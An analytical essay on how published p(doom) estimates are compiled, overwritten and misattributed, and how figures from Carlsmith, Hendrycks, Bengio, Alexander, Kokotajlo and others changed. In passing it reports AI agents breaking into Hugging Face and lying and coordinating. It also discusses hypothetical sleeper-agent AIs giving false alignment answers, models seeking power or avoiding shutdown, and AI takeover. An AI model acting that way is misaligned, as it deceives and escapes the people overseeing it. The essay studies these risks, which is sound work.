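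A chart on Simon Fraser University's website, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It groups people by their reasoning about whether humans can control AI from outside, with groups ranging from "tractable" to "near-certain" doom. This addresses a weakness of ranked lists, because two people can reach the same number for opposite reasons. But the compilers must decide which group each person belongs in, and a number given in an interview without explanation may not tell them enough. The chart also marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI, with a note that this is not an accusation of dishonesty. Its sources are described in general terms: interviews, surveys, social media posts and public statements. The scale runs from 0% to 100% and there is no time axis, so the chart can't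 show how anyone's view changed.

### What overwriting does to the record

Readers can check why each figure changed by comparing the late 2026 table with an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia's *P(doom)*. Six of the people listed in both have different figures.

| Person | August 2025 | March 2026 | Late 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 50% | 50% | 20% | Editors reread a 2023 article |
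| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 50% | 10–90% | Editors replaced a 2024 article with his 2022 essay |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | 10–30% | 10–20% | Editors changed the range but kept the same article |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 99.9–99.999999% | 99.9–99.999999% | Editors added a post from March 2024 |
| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | 12% | 12% | He gave a new figure in August 2025 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 60% | 70% | 70% | He gave a new figure in September 2025 |

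Of the six people whose figures differ between the two versions, only Mowshowitz and Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had said anything new. The other four changes are editorial, and two of them replaced or extended a figure with an older statement. A difference between versions therefore does not by itself show that someone changed their mind.

A figure can also stay the same while its cited source changes. In August 2025, the table cited reports from 2023 for Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. By March 2026, the editors had replaced those reports with a September 2025 Axios article that had his 25% figure in its headline. The table now dates the whole range to September 2025, although the 10% end is from 2023.

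PauseAI's list has a similar problem. In a copy from around the start of 2024, Geoffrey Hinton is third from the bottom, and the caption describes his figure as the "chance of extinction in the next 30 years if unregulated". In a copy from around spring 2024, the caption gives the period as 20 years and no longer mentions regulation. By November 2024 he was eleventh from the bottom, and PauseAI reported that he had "recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity" and had earlier mentioned 10%.

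A good outcome for humanity requires much more than avoiding extinction, so these figures are probabilities of different things. The new caption keeps the old 10% but omits the time horizon and the condition, which a reader would need to notice the difference. The word "recently" was still there in May 2026, at least 18 months later.

Other rows lost their definitions entirely. Buterin's first caption, which defined his figure as the probability of AI takeover, was gone by spring 2024. Paul Christiano's row lost a caption about cumulative risk that year as it moved well up the list. AI Impacts still marked his 2019 figure as his latest.

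Pause IA's *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a French version of the late 2024 list, introduced new errors. In the English caption for Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, the remaining 60% of his probability "consists largely of 'we can pause'". The French caption uses the verb "considèrent" ("believe"), which turns the 60% into a share of people who believe we can pause. The French introduction also defines doom as the annihilation of the human species, then lists disasters that many people would survive.

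Compilations also refer readers to one another. Globaia's later chart, *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, cites a source for each person but directs readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for further references. If the same number appears in three compilations, two compilers may simply have copied it from the third.

### The wrong question and the wrong person

The editors first listed Karnofsky's probability as 50%, citing a magazine article. They later cited his own essay instead, which is a better kind of source, and changed the figure to 10–90%. This made the entry worse, because the essay gives 10% and 90% only as the limits of the opinions he finds reasonable. Jan Leike's entry has the same range, but Leike did accept it as his own, so the two identical entries mean different things.

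Karnofsky has since said something closer to the deleted figure. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, gave roughly even odds of things going well even if humanity stays reckless. These odds are conditional on recklessness, and a future can fail to go well without an AI takeover, so they are not a plain p(doom).

Three different figures are attributed to the philosopher William MacAskill. Aird's 2020 copy gives 1% for existential risk from all causes this century. Wikipedia gives 1% to 10%, undated, citing a 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. A summary by the maker of a search tool for 392 podcast episodes gives 10% to 20%. The first figure covers asteroids and nuclear war as well as AI, and the other two don't specify an outcome or a time horizon, so the rising numbers don't establish that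 MacAskill grew more alarmed, although he does say in the interview that he has "really changed" his view of how soon human-level AI might come. The two later figures might conflict, or they might answer different questions. Wikipedia's is at least easier to check, because its reference leads to a particular minute of the interview.

The search tool's summary also wrongly attributes a figure of about 10% to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman says, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%," and asks Pichai for his. Pichai doesn't give a number, but replies that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" and that he is optimistic because all of humanity would work together to prevent the danger if it became serious enough.

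This error probably arose because the words "my p(doom) is about 10%" appear in an episode with Pichai's name in the title, and a text search can find the sentence without showing who said it. Wikipedia's editors, working from the same transcript, correctly credited Fridman. The summary may contain a second error of this kind. It gives a figure of around 20% for both the blogger Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, but Wikipedia lists Kokotajlo at 70% to 80%, based on a video from April 2025.

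Pichai's actual answer would be hard to fit into one row of a list. He distinguishes the risk if people don't respond from the risk once they do, and he thinks the first lowers the second by prompting people to act. Readers would miss this whether a list entered him at 10% or left him out.

### Who gets a row

People usually get on a list by giving a number when someone asks for one. Some interviewers ask nearly everyone they interview. Four of the 39 rows in Wikipedia's table rely on Liron Shapira's show Doom Debates, including one for Destiny, a live streamer and political commentator. The table also lists the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose.

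Ten of the 15 people in AI Impacts' table are missing from Wikipedia's, including Carlsmith, Grace and Shah, who have all discussed their estimates at length. Inclusion on Wikipedia seems to depend more on fame than on how carefully someone made their estimate. That is understandable in an encyclopedia, but it makes Wikipedia's table a poor sample of AI safety researchers.

Lists can also prompt people to post figures, which the lists then collect. Yampolskiy posted his 99.999999% in March 2024 with a link to PauseAI's list. That figure means odds of about 100 million to 1, while the 99.9% in the same Wikipedia row means about 1,000 to 1. A reply to a public ranking may be partly a joke or a gesture, and readers can't tell the tone from a table row.

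People who reject the question are much harder to find. When readers objected that the podcast summary included only people who gave 10% or more, its author agreed that AI safety podcasts favour guests who already take the problem seriously. Critics of the premise rarely go on such shows, and those who do tend to dispute it instead of giving a figure. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis each have a row with ">0%", but Pichai, who said at least as much, has none.

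Lists do include figures for some critics, but these can misrepresent their views. The August 2025 table put Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, at 0%, with a footnote explaining that he doesn't consider human extinction necessarily bad. His figure therefore reflected his view of what counts as a catastrophe and doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. By March 2026 the editors had removed him. The table then included Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at −60% to −50%, although a probability can't be negative. He is no longer listed either.

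Rows can disappear for less obvious reasons. David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor, was in the table at 85% in August 2025, missing in March 2026 and back at 85% later that year. Removing and restoring his row would have changed the table's average without any change in his view.

### What a sound record would store

The remedy is to record each statement separately, instead of one current value per person. Legg's 2011 answer, for example, could look like this:

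| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind |
| Date of the statement | 2011 |
| Question | How likely are negative consequences, meaning human extinction, as a result of badly done AI? |
| Answer in his words | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this." |
| Outcome | Human extinction |
| Horizon | Within a year of something like human-level AI |
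| Condition | Somebody builds such an AI, and does it badly |
| Weight given to others' opinions | Not stated |
| Source | The original interview |
| Has the compiler read it? | Yes |

In a better list, compilers would add an entry for each new statement and keep the old one. They would log their own corrections separately, so that readers wouldn't mistake the correction of Bengio's figure from 50% to 20% for a change of mind. They would also quote what people said when they declined to give a number.

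Most of these fields already exist somewhere, but compiling and maintaining them is laborious. Aird recorded whether he had read the source, AI Impacts has the exact question, and Wikipedia sometimes links to the minute of a recording. Aird last updated his list on 1 May 2023, according to its front sheet, where he offers to hand over to anyone who would build a better version. AI Impacts last changed its page in December 2023. These two compilations are the most careful, but they stop before most of the statements now debated. Wikipedia and PauseAI, which are easier to maintain, have continued.

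A full record would also have to show when researchers declined to give their views. After Google set up an internal ethics board for DeepMind, someone asked Legg for a follow-up interview to find out whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011. Legg replied that he and his colleagues weren't talking to the media at the time. Including that exchange would help readers avoid mistaking his silence for an unchanged belief.

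## Researchers whose figures rose

In an April 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate "has gone up, and is now at >10%". He left the old figure and its calculation in place. Both estimates appear in the AI Impacts table.

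### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the route to catastrophe into six premises. It gives each one a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith said he used the year 2070 to remind his audience that they would probably live to see whether the claims were right.

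Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked its superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) compares their estimates with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The numbers in the last column below are invented to show how little each premise's probability has to change for his total to double.

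| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI agents that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that understand what power is good for | 65% | 80% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 46% |
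| Some agents in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 46% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 10% |

No premise in the invented column has a probability more than 12 percentage points above Carlsmith's. But the first five probabilities are each about 1.15 times his, so their product is about twice the product of his first five.

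Only the third and fifth premises, which he put at 40% each, could double the total on their own, by rising to 80%. He gave the third only 40% because an agent only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, which doesn't require perfect goals, and because he expected testing to catch many problems beforehand. He also noted that 50 years is a long time for research. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control, and that the world might react in time.

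He did not say in the 2022 note which premises he had changed, or why. Faster AI progress is an obvious possible reason. If it affected only the first premise, it could raise the product to no more than 7.9%, even if he were certain that such agents will be feasible by 2070. But it could also raise his probability for the third premise, because it leaves researchers less time to make the agents safe.

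The two figures are comparable, except that the newer one may cover more cases. In 2021 Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two to the product to cover power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. If the newer figure includes those, the comparable 2021 figure is 6% or 7%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so the new figure is just above that range. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

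### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

A commenter on the forum version, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that the 5% estimate amounts to being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which sounds much bolder. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that the report's focus on what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen may push everyone's estimates down. Lifland would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

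Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. When judging a later premise, they may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. For example, someone who fully imagined that AI agents had already done $1 trillion of damage, despite every warning, might be much less confident that governments would stop the next attempt. Carlsmith checked his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again gave about 5%, and then in terms of things going well, which gave the same result. He didn't think these checks proved much, because he was already used to his original six numbers.

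The superforecasters' answers suggest that the method of estimation affects the result. Their direct estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%, but multiplying their median estimates for the individual premises gives about 0.2%. A person who multiplied in one year and estimated the total directly in the next could therefore publish a much higher figure without having learned anything new about AI.

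An estimate built from more steps can change even more. The blogger Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, uses a model with 11 steps. A year earlier, it gave him about 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He applied discounts for bias and for things the model missed, which cut the figure by a factor of eleven, to 3.38%. His total is now 17.42%, partly because he has since changed his probabilities for several steps. The two decimal places are hard to take seriously when the discounts had such a large effect.

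### What Carlsmith has said since

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' 1%. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he does. The gap is also partly about values. The superforecasters gave only 40% to the sixth premise, that permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics.

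In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the post announcing the move, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave the technology that companies like Anthropic are building a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because it has no deadline and isn't explicitly limited to AI systems that seek power. "Double-digit" is also consistent with no change in his view since 2022.

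But Carlsmith says that his belief did change, which his figures, "more than 10%" and then "double-digit", do not show. He had spent much of the previous year writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, and doing so "increased my pessimism about the situation". As he describes it, the plan is either to get lucky, because controlling superintelligence turns out not to need rapid scientific advances, or to rely on AI systems below that level to make those advances very quickly. People would struggle to check the AI systems' work, the systems might be trying to undermine it, and nobody could learn by trial and error from a failure that ends human control.

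Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses hypothetical percentages that are not new estimates. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, where the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country gets there alone, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. He uses these numbers to show that each country may have good reason to hold back if the other does.

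### Dan Hendrycks: from about 20% to more than 80%

Hendrycks's figure changed by far the most. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him as saying in 2023, "[M]y p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past." He added, "Two years ago it was ~20%."

He gave both figures together and used the same term for both, so they are presumably estimates of the same outcome, although he didn't define doom or give a deadline. But the 20% is a recollection, and people who have become much more worried may remember being calmer than they were. A figure published in 2021 would be better evidence. His statement also gives no reason for the change.

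### Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin

Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, went from 60% to 70%. He gave the first figure in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee, according to Sizzltek's copy of Wikipedia's table. He gave the second in September 2025 on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. That episode's title includes "Longer Timelines" and "RL-induced Doom" (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results). The title suggests that he had grown more worried about how companies train their models, even while expecting the most powerful ones to take longer, but it is weak evidence of his reasons. The two figures are probably comparable, since Mowshowitz uses the term "p(doom)" constantly, but the lists give no definition or deadline for either.

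His more recent remarks are mixed. On 20 November 2026, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he wrote that "even those of us expecting fast were wrong", because AI progress had been faster still. Six days later, in *AI #196*, a Thanksgiving edition of his newsletter, he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". Neither remark can be converted into a probability. Someone at either 40% or 70% might well say that humanity doesn't yet seem doomed.

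Buterin's rise from 10% to 12% is the smallest, and may not be a real change. He gave the 12% to Liron Shapira in August 2025. The earlier 10% could have been a rounded figure. An early caption described it as the probability of AI takeover, and it isn't clear whether the 12% is also for takeover. The lists give no reason for the increase.

### Daniel Kokotajlo: no clear rise

Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in 2023, "I think AI doom is 70% likely", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. He is now usually listed at 70% to 80%, from a video published in April 2025. The new range starts at the old figure, so his estimate may not have changed.

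In the same 2023 exchange, a reader remembered Kokotajlo giving a figure of 85% not long before and asked why he had lowered it. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the number and explained what had changed. He added that he felt much less certain about his p(doom) than about when powerful AI would arrive. If the reader's memory was right, his estimates were 85%, then 70%, then 70% to 80%, so he was no more pessimistic in 2025 than at the start.

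By 2026 he was again giving a plain 70%, in an interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. According to Timewell (2026), a company website, he meant the chance of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, and he said extinction was only one possible form of it. Many people took the figure for the chance of human extinction.

Kokotajlo made a similar correction on 27 November 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced him as someone who believes AI is likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then. This claim can't be compared with his 70% because it is about takeover within a couple of years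 and assumes that the companies don't slow down substantially.

His 2023 comments show roughly how much the condition matters. He said about two thirds of his hope came from people agreeing not to build the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, which he thought was about 20% likely. The rest came mainly from finding a good goal to train AI systems towards, such as honesty. If he had counted every such delay as a success, all of his 70% would have fallen in the 80% of futures without a delay, making his figure for those futures 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%.

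### Percentage points and odds

Mowshowitz's figure rose by ten percentage points and Carlsmith's by about five, but Carlsmith's was the larger change of mind. The ratio of the new odds to the old measures how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the change. Carlsmith's odds more than doubled, from 1:19 to at least 1:9, while Mowshowitz's rose by just over half, from 3:2 to 7:3.

| Person | Change | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by | Like for like? |
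|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | About 20% (2021) to more than 80% (2023) | Over 60 | Over 16 | Probably, but the 20% is from memory |
| Carlsmith | About 5% (2021) to more than 10% (2022) | Over 5 | Over 2.1 | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | 60% (2023) to 70% (2025) | 10 | 1.6 | Probably |
| Buterin | 10% to 12% (2025) | 2 | 1.2 | Unclear |
| Kokotajlo | 70% (2023) to 70–80% (2025) | 0 to 10 | 1 to 1.7 | Unclear, and perhaps no change |

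Evidence as strong as Mowshowitz's would have taken Carlsmith from 5% to less than 8%, and evidence as strong as Carlsmith's would have taken Mowshowitz from 60% to 76%. Hendrycks's odds rose by a much larger factor, which would have taken Carlsmith from 5% to about 46%.

Odds are better for judging how much somebody has changed their mind, but percentage points are still the right measure of what is at stake. If both men were talking about extinction, Mowshowitz's ten-point rise would imply twice as many additional expected deaths as Carlsmith's five-point rise.

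In 2023 Kokotajlo called people who put the probability below about 20% "very unreasonable". One reader objected that 20% and 70% are closer in odds than 90% and 99%. Kokotajlo agreed that odds were the right measure, but thought the comparison missed a difference in what people expect by default. He expects disaster, with a few unlikely ways for things to turn out well. He thought someone at 10% to 20% must expect things to turn out well, with a few unlikely ways for them to end in disaster, and he couldn't understand how anyone familiar with the problem would.

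Another participant, whose estimate was 20% to 30%, said he hadn't reached it this way. He too would expect doom if people made only small efforts to prevent it, but he expected large efforts. Most of the gap between the two men's figures therefore came from how they expected people to respond.

### The reasons people give

Hendrycks gave no reasons in his statement, and neither did Carlsmith in his 2022 note, although their figures rose the most of any in the table. Carlsmith in 2025 and Kokotajlo in 2023 gave the fullest explanations, but Carlsmith gave no precise new figure and Kokotajlo's figure had gone down.

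Faster progress in AI capabilities should raise a person's figure only if they had expected slower progress. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, Kokotajlo said that AI capabilities were almost exactly on track for a scenario he had written earlier, in which AI takes over in 2027. He had also expected the big companies to start racing, so none of this gave him a reason to raise his figure. The economist Noah Smith did raise his, and Shapira says AI agents contributed to the change. Paul Christiano also bases his warnings about the coming year largely on the speed of recent progress.

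By November 2026 Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. On Patel's podcast he debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who had seen the same progress but was much less alarmed. They disagree mainly about what happens when AI systems improve AI using a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that this will produce a huge acceleration within about three years. Erdil puts the probability at 10% to 20%, because he doesn't think the evidence so far supports more.

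Carlsmith became more pessimistic about alignment by examining a plan closely, without any new experiment. In contrast, new research on reading and steering what happens inside AI models had slightly encouraged Kokotajlo in 2023. He didn't think it came close to solving the problem, but it suggested that researchers weren't on entirely the wrong track.

The conduct of AI companies also gave researchers reasons for both higher and lower figures. Kokotajlo had feared that the companies would insist AI was safe and dismiss anyone who disagreed, and that governments would believe them until it was too late. Instead, OpenAI and others said openly that superintelligence might come soon and might kill everyone, which made that future less likely and lowered his figure. Carlsmith complained in 2025 that every company on track to build superintelligence, including his new employer, was heading for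 the same bet on luck and AI help, "or something worse". Politics also matters to Kokotajlo, and Lawfare reports that he has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt his plan for delaying superintelligence.

The same events can also lead one person to raise their estimate and another to lower it. In the 2023 exchange, another participant agreed with Kokotajlo that things were going better than he had expected, but said that his p(doom) had probably risen. He thought some of the worst futures had become less likely, but so had some of the best, such as those where AI progress stalls before human level or humanity handles the danger especially well.

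Suppose somebody gives 20% to futures where safety is certain, 10% to futures where doom is certain, and 70% to futures where doom is 60% likely. Their total probability of doom is 52%. If events rule out both extremes, it rises to 60%. If they had started with 10% on certain safety and 20% on certain doom, the same events would have lowered their total from 62% to 60%.

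## Researchers whose figures fell or who grew more hopeful

Falls are much harder to find than rises. Only two well-sourced cases have been found, those of Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Nathan Young, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate may also have fallen, from 85% to 70%, but the 85% comes from a reader's memory. The later figures listed for Rohin Shah and Katja Grace are higher than their earlier ones, and there is only one figure for Neel Nanda, so it isn't possible to tell whether his estimate changed.

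Alexander and Young are writers, not alignment researchers. Yoshua Bengio is the best-known researcher to become more hopeful, though he did so without giving a number.

### How Bengio got 20%

ABC reported two inputs for Bengio's July 2023 figure of 20%, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that it would be turned against humanity. Multiplied together, these give more than 25%.

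The most likely explanation is a missing input, since ABC presented these two as only some of several. It may have been the chance that such an attack would succeed. If the second input was 50%, the missing one would be 80% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2), and if it was 60%, the missing one would be about 67%. Rounding could also explain part of the gap, because "around, like, 20 per cent" could include 25%. It also isn't clear that the inputs should be multiplied. If the second doesn't assume that human-level AI has arrived, the chance of both could be anything from just above zero to 50%.

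Whatever he left out, his total implies about a 40% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, assuming nearly all the risk comes from such AI (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

His 50% for human-level AI already reflected a large change of mind. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that month, Bengio (2023) said leading scientists had thought such AI was decades or even centuries away. He now believed it could come within two decades, possibly within a few years. He later told Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was remote because he wanted to feel good about his work. After ChatGPT came out, concern for his children's future outweighed that wish.

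### Hope in January, alarm in September

In October 2025 Bengio was still warning that the race between AI companies could bring human extinction closer, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. By January, Bengio, who had felt "desperate" three years earlier, was saying that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, as Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*.

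The reason was his research at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Today's models learn to imitate human writing and then to produce whatever earns rewards, and Bengio thinks both stages give them goals that nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would separate established facts, such as mathematical proofs, from things people have merely said. If many people insisted that the Earth was flat, it should conclude that they held a false belief. Companies could use this predictor to block another AI's action whenever the probability of harm was too high. Later, they could turn it into an agent by asking which actions would achieve a goal safely.

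In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that about eight months of mathematical work had made him more hopeful. He believed he had found conditions under which an AI system would almost certainly do no harm of its own accord. These conditions don't protect against people who use AI to do harm, and he now thought a worldwide dictatorship built with AI "probably even more likely" than an accidental loss of control. He said he ranked them this way because he could now see a way to avoid losing control, so the ranking doesn't imply that he thought dictatorship had become more likely.

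He also said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable. This was a statement about how much risk he would tolerate, but someone compiling estimates could mistake it for a drop in his estimate from 20% to 1%.

Bengio's plan may come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a full-scale model would cost billions. A commenter on the interview raised the further problem that some developers would ask an honest AI whether their plans were safe, but others would only ask it how to build superintelligence. Bengio says the technical work must come with international agreements.

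In May 2026, The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* described him as renewing his warning about the next decade. But the interview was from October 2025, and *Fortune* had just republished it. Dating his statements by when the articles appeared would wrongly suggest that he had changed his mind again.

Bengio's tone did darken after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argued that such behaviour could become more severe as AI improves, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. Days later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). Van Dyk (2026), in *Un des pionniers de l'IA dit qu'il est temps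 de «se réveiller»*, reports that Bengio saw the summer's events as a turning point. In late November he warned of "huge dangers" (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

These warnings are compatible with his optimism in January, when he said that safe AI was possible. He was now saying that companies were building unsafe AI. He also told AFP that people like him had expected this for a long time, so the break-in may not have changed his probability much. He still voiced some optimism, and Canada and Germany had just given him a new reason for it by awarding LawZero about US$216 million.

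Bengio doesn't appear to have attached a new probability to any of this, and Wikipedia still lists his 2023 figure.

### Why hope without a number can't be scored

We can't tell from Bengio's optimism whether his p(doom) fell, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he thinks Scientist AI would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 5%, but that companies have only a 20% chance of adopting it in time. His probability of catastrophe given human-level AI is then 33% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40%). If fast progress has also raised his probability of human-level AI within a decade from 50% to 90%, his total is about 30%, which is higher than in 2023. If he instead thinks adoption is 80% likely, his total is about 11%, which is lower than in 2023. Both totals are consistent with what he has said.

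Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of catastrophe scores 0.04 if there is no catastrophe and 0.64 if there is one. For a 5% forecast, the scores are 0.0025 and about 0.90. The statement "more optimistic by a big margin" gives no probability, so it can't be scored this way, whatever happens.

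The size of the change is also unknown. "A big margin" could describe a fall from 90% to 60% or from 20% to 5%. Geoffrey Hinton has made hopeful remarks too, but he has not lowered his estimate of 10% to 20%.

Hope can also come partly from mood, which isn't evidence about AI. Richard Smith, a co-author of the book behind the Simon Fraser University chart, was "depressed as hell" in December 2025. He vowed to lighten up over Christmas so as not to burden his friends and family, he recalls in *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (2026).

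### Scott Alexander: from about 33% to 20%

Alexander (2023), in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, put the chance of human extinction at "probably around 33%". He said he went back and forth more than he could justify.

He was hopeful because he expected AIs as clever as the greatest human scientists to arrive before any AI that could secretly invent weapons that kill everyone. These earlier AIs would still be willing to do useful work, and millions of them might solve alignment in time. His main fear was that some would be "sleeper agents", which behave well until they get a chance to pursue other goals. If asked to solve alignment, they would give a convincing but wrong answer.

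By June 2026 his figure was 20%. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines a "point of no return" after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The 20% is his probability that the first AI systems to pass that point will want to eliminate people. His two figures are closely comparable, because both are essentially about extinction and neither has a deadline. The newer one is conditional on AI reaching that point, so his unconditional figure could be slightly lower.

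In the same essay, Alexander gives a 30% chance that, even if AI doesn't eliminate humanity, something else will permanently curtail humanity's potential, such as an abhorrent regime or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. That makes his probability of existential catastrophe 44% (20% + 0.8 × 30%). This is not a rise from the 33% he gave in 2023, because the older figure covers only extinction.

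Alexander doesn't say why he lowered his estimate from 33%. He still relies on the argument that AI systems could solve alignment in time. In the newer essay, he also cites language models, which he finds "surprisingly friendly and non-plotting". He is also encouraged by research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave badly in general. He reasons that good behaviour might spread in the same way. But he suspects that he is more optimistic than most people in AI safety because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

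His figure might have fallen further. He settled on 20% before he considered a pause in AI development realistic, and he now gives a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. Taking that into account could lower his figure to 12% (0.6 × 20%), but he rejects this calculation because a pause would mostly delay the danger, and because pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway. He thinks his true figure is now a few points below 20%, but he rounds it up because people get annoyed by numbers as specific as 18%. He admits he may also be too attached to 20%, which sounds neither too high nor too low.

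He wrote this a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't reflect that event.

### Nathan Young: from 5% to about 1%

In *My AI vibes are shifting*, Young says his p(doom) fell from 5% to "like 1%" over a couple of years. He calls this a "vibewise" figure and says he wrote the post in about 30 minutes. He probably wrote it in late 2025 or the months just before, because he mentions the failure of a proposed moratorium, apparently the ban on US states' AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025.

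Young separates the risk that AI poses to any civilisation like ours from the risk created by recent decisions. He considers the first much more important, but most of his reasons for optimism concern the second. He thought forecasts of AGI were moving later, which would leave more time for regulation. He also thought AI revenue was spreading across more companies, making it less likely that one would become too powerful to govern, and that the public was starting to dislike AI. His point about forecasts looks weak after the rapid progress of 2026.

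Young's one clear reason for optimism about the more important risk is that people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world. Alexander found the research on emergent misalignment encouraging, but Young counts it as uncertain. He worries that giving a model a strong sense of good behaviour may also give it a strong sense of bad behaviour. A commenter on *My AI vibes are shifting* couldn't see how the listed considerations justified a fall from 5% to 1%. The objection is fair, since that change requires evidence strong enough to cut the odds by a factor of five.

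| Person | Change | Percentage points | Odds divided by | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | About 33% (2023) to 20% (2026) | 13 | 2 | Nearly |
| Young | 5% to about 1% (probably 2025) | 4 | 5 | Probably, but he defines neither figure |
| Kokotajlo | 85% to 70% (2023) | 15 | 2.4 | Unclear, and the 85% is a reader's memory |

### Why there are so few falls

Events may have given people little reason to lower their figures, which fits the second half of 2026 well. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes becoming frightened after the Hugging Face break-in, following years of reading about extinction without quite believing that it could happen soon. In August, Liam Robins's *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reported a rise. Alexander's and Young's figures both seem to have fallen before July.

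It fits the earlier years less well, because some of the news was reassuring. Language models turned out friendlier than Alexander had feared, and AI companies were more open about the dangers than Kokotajlo had expected.

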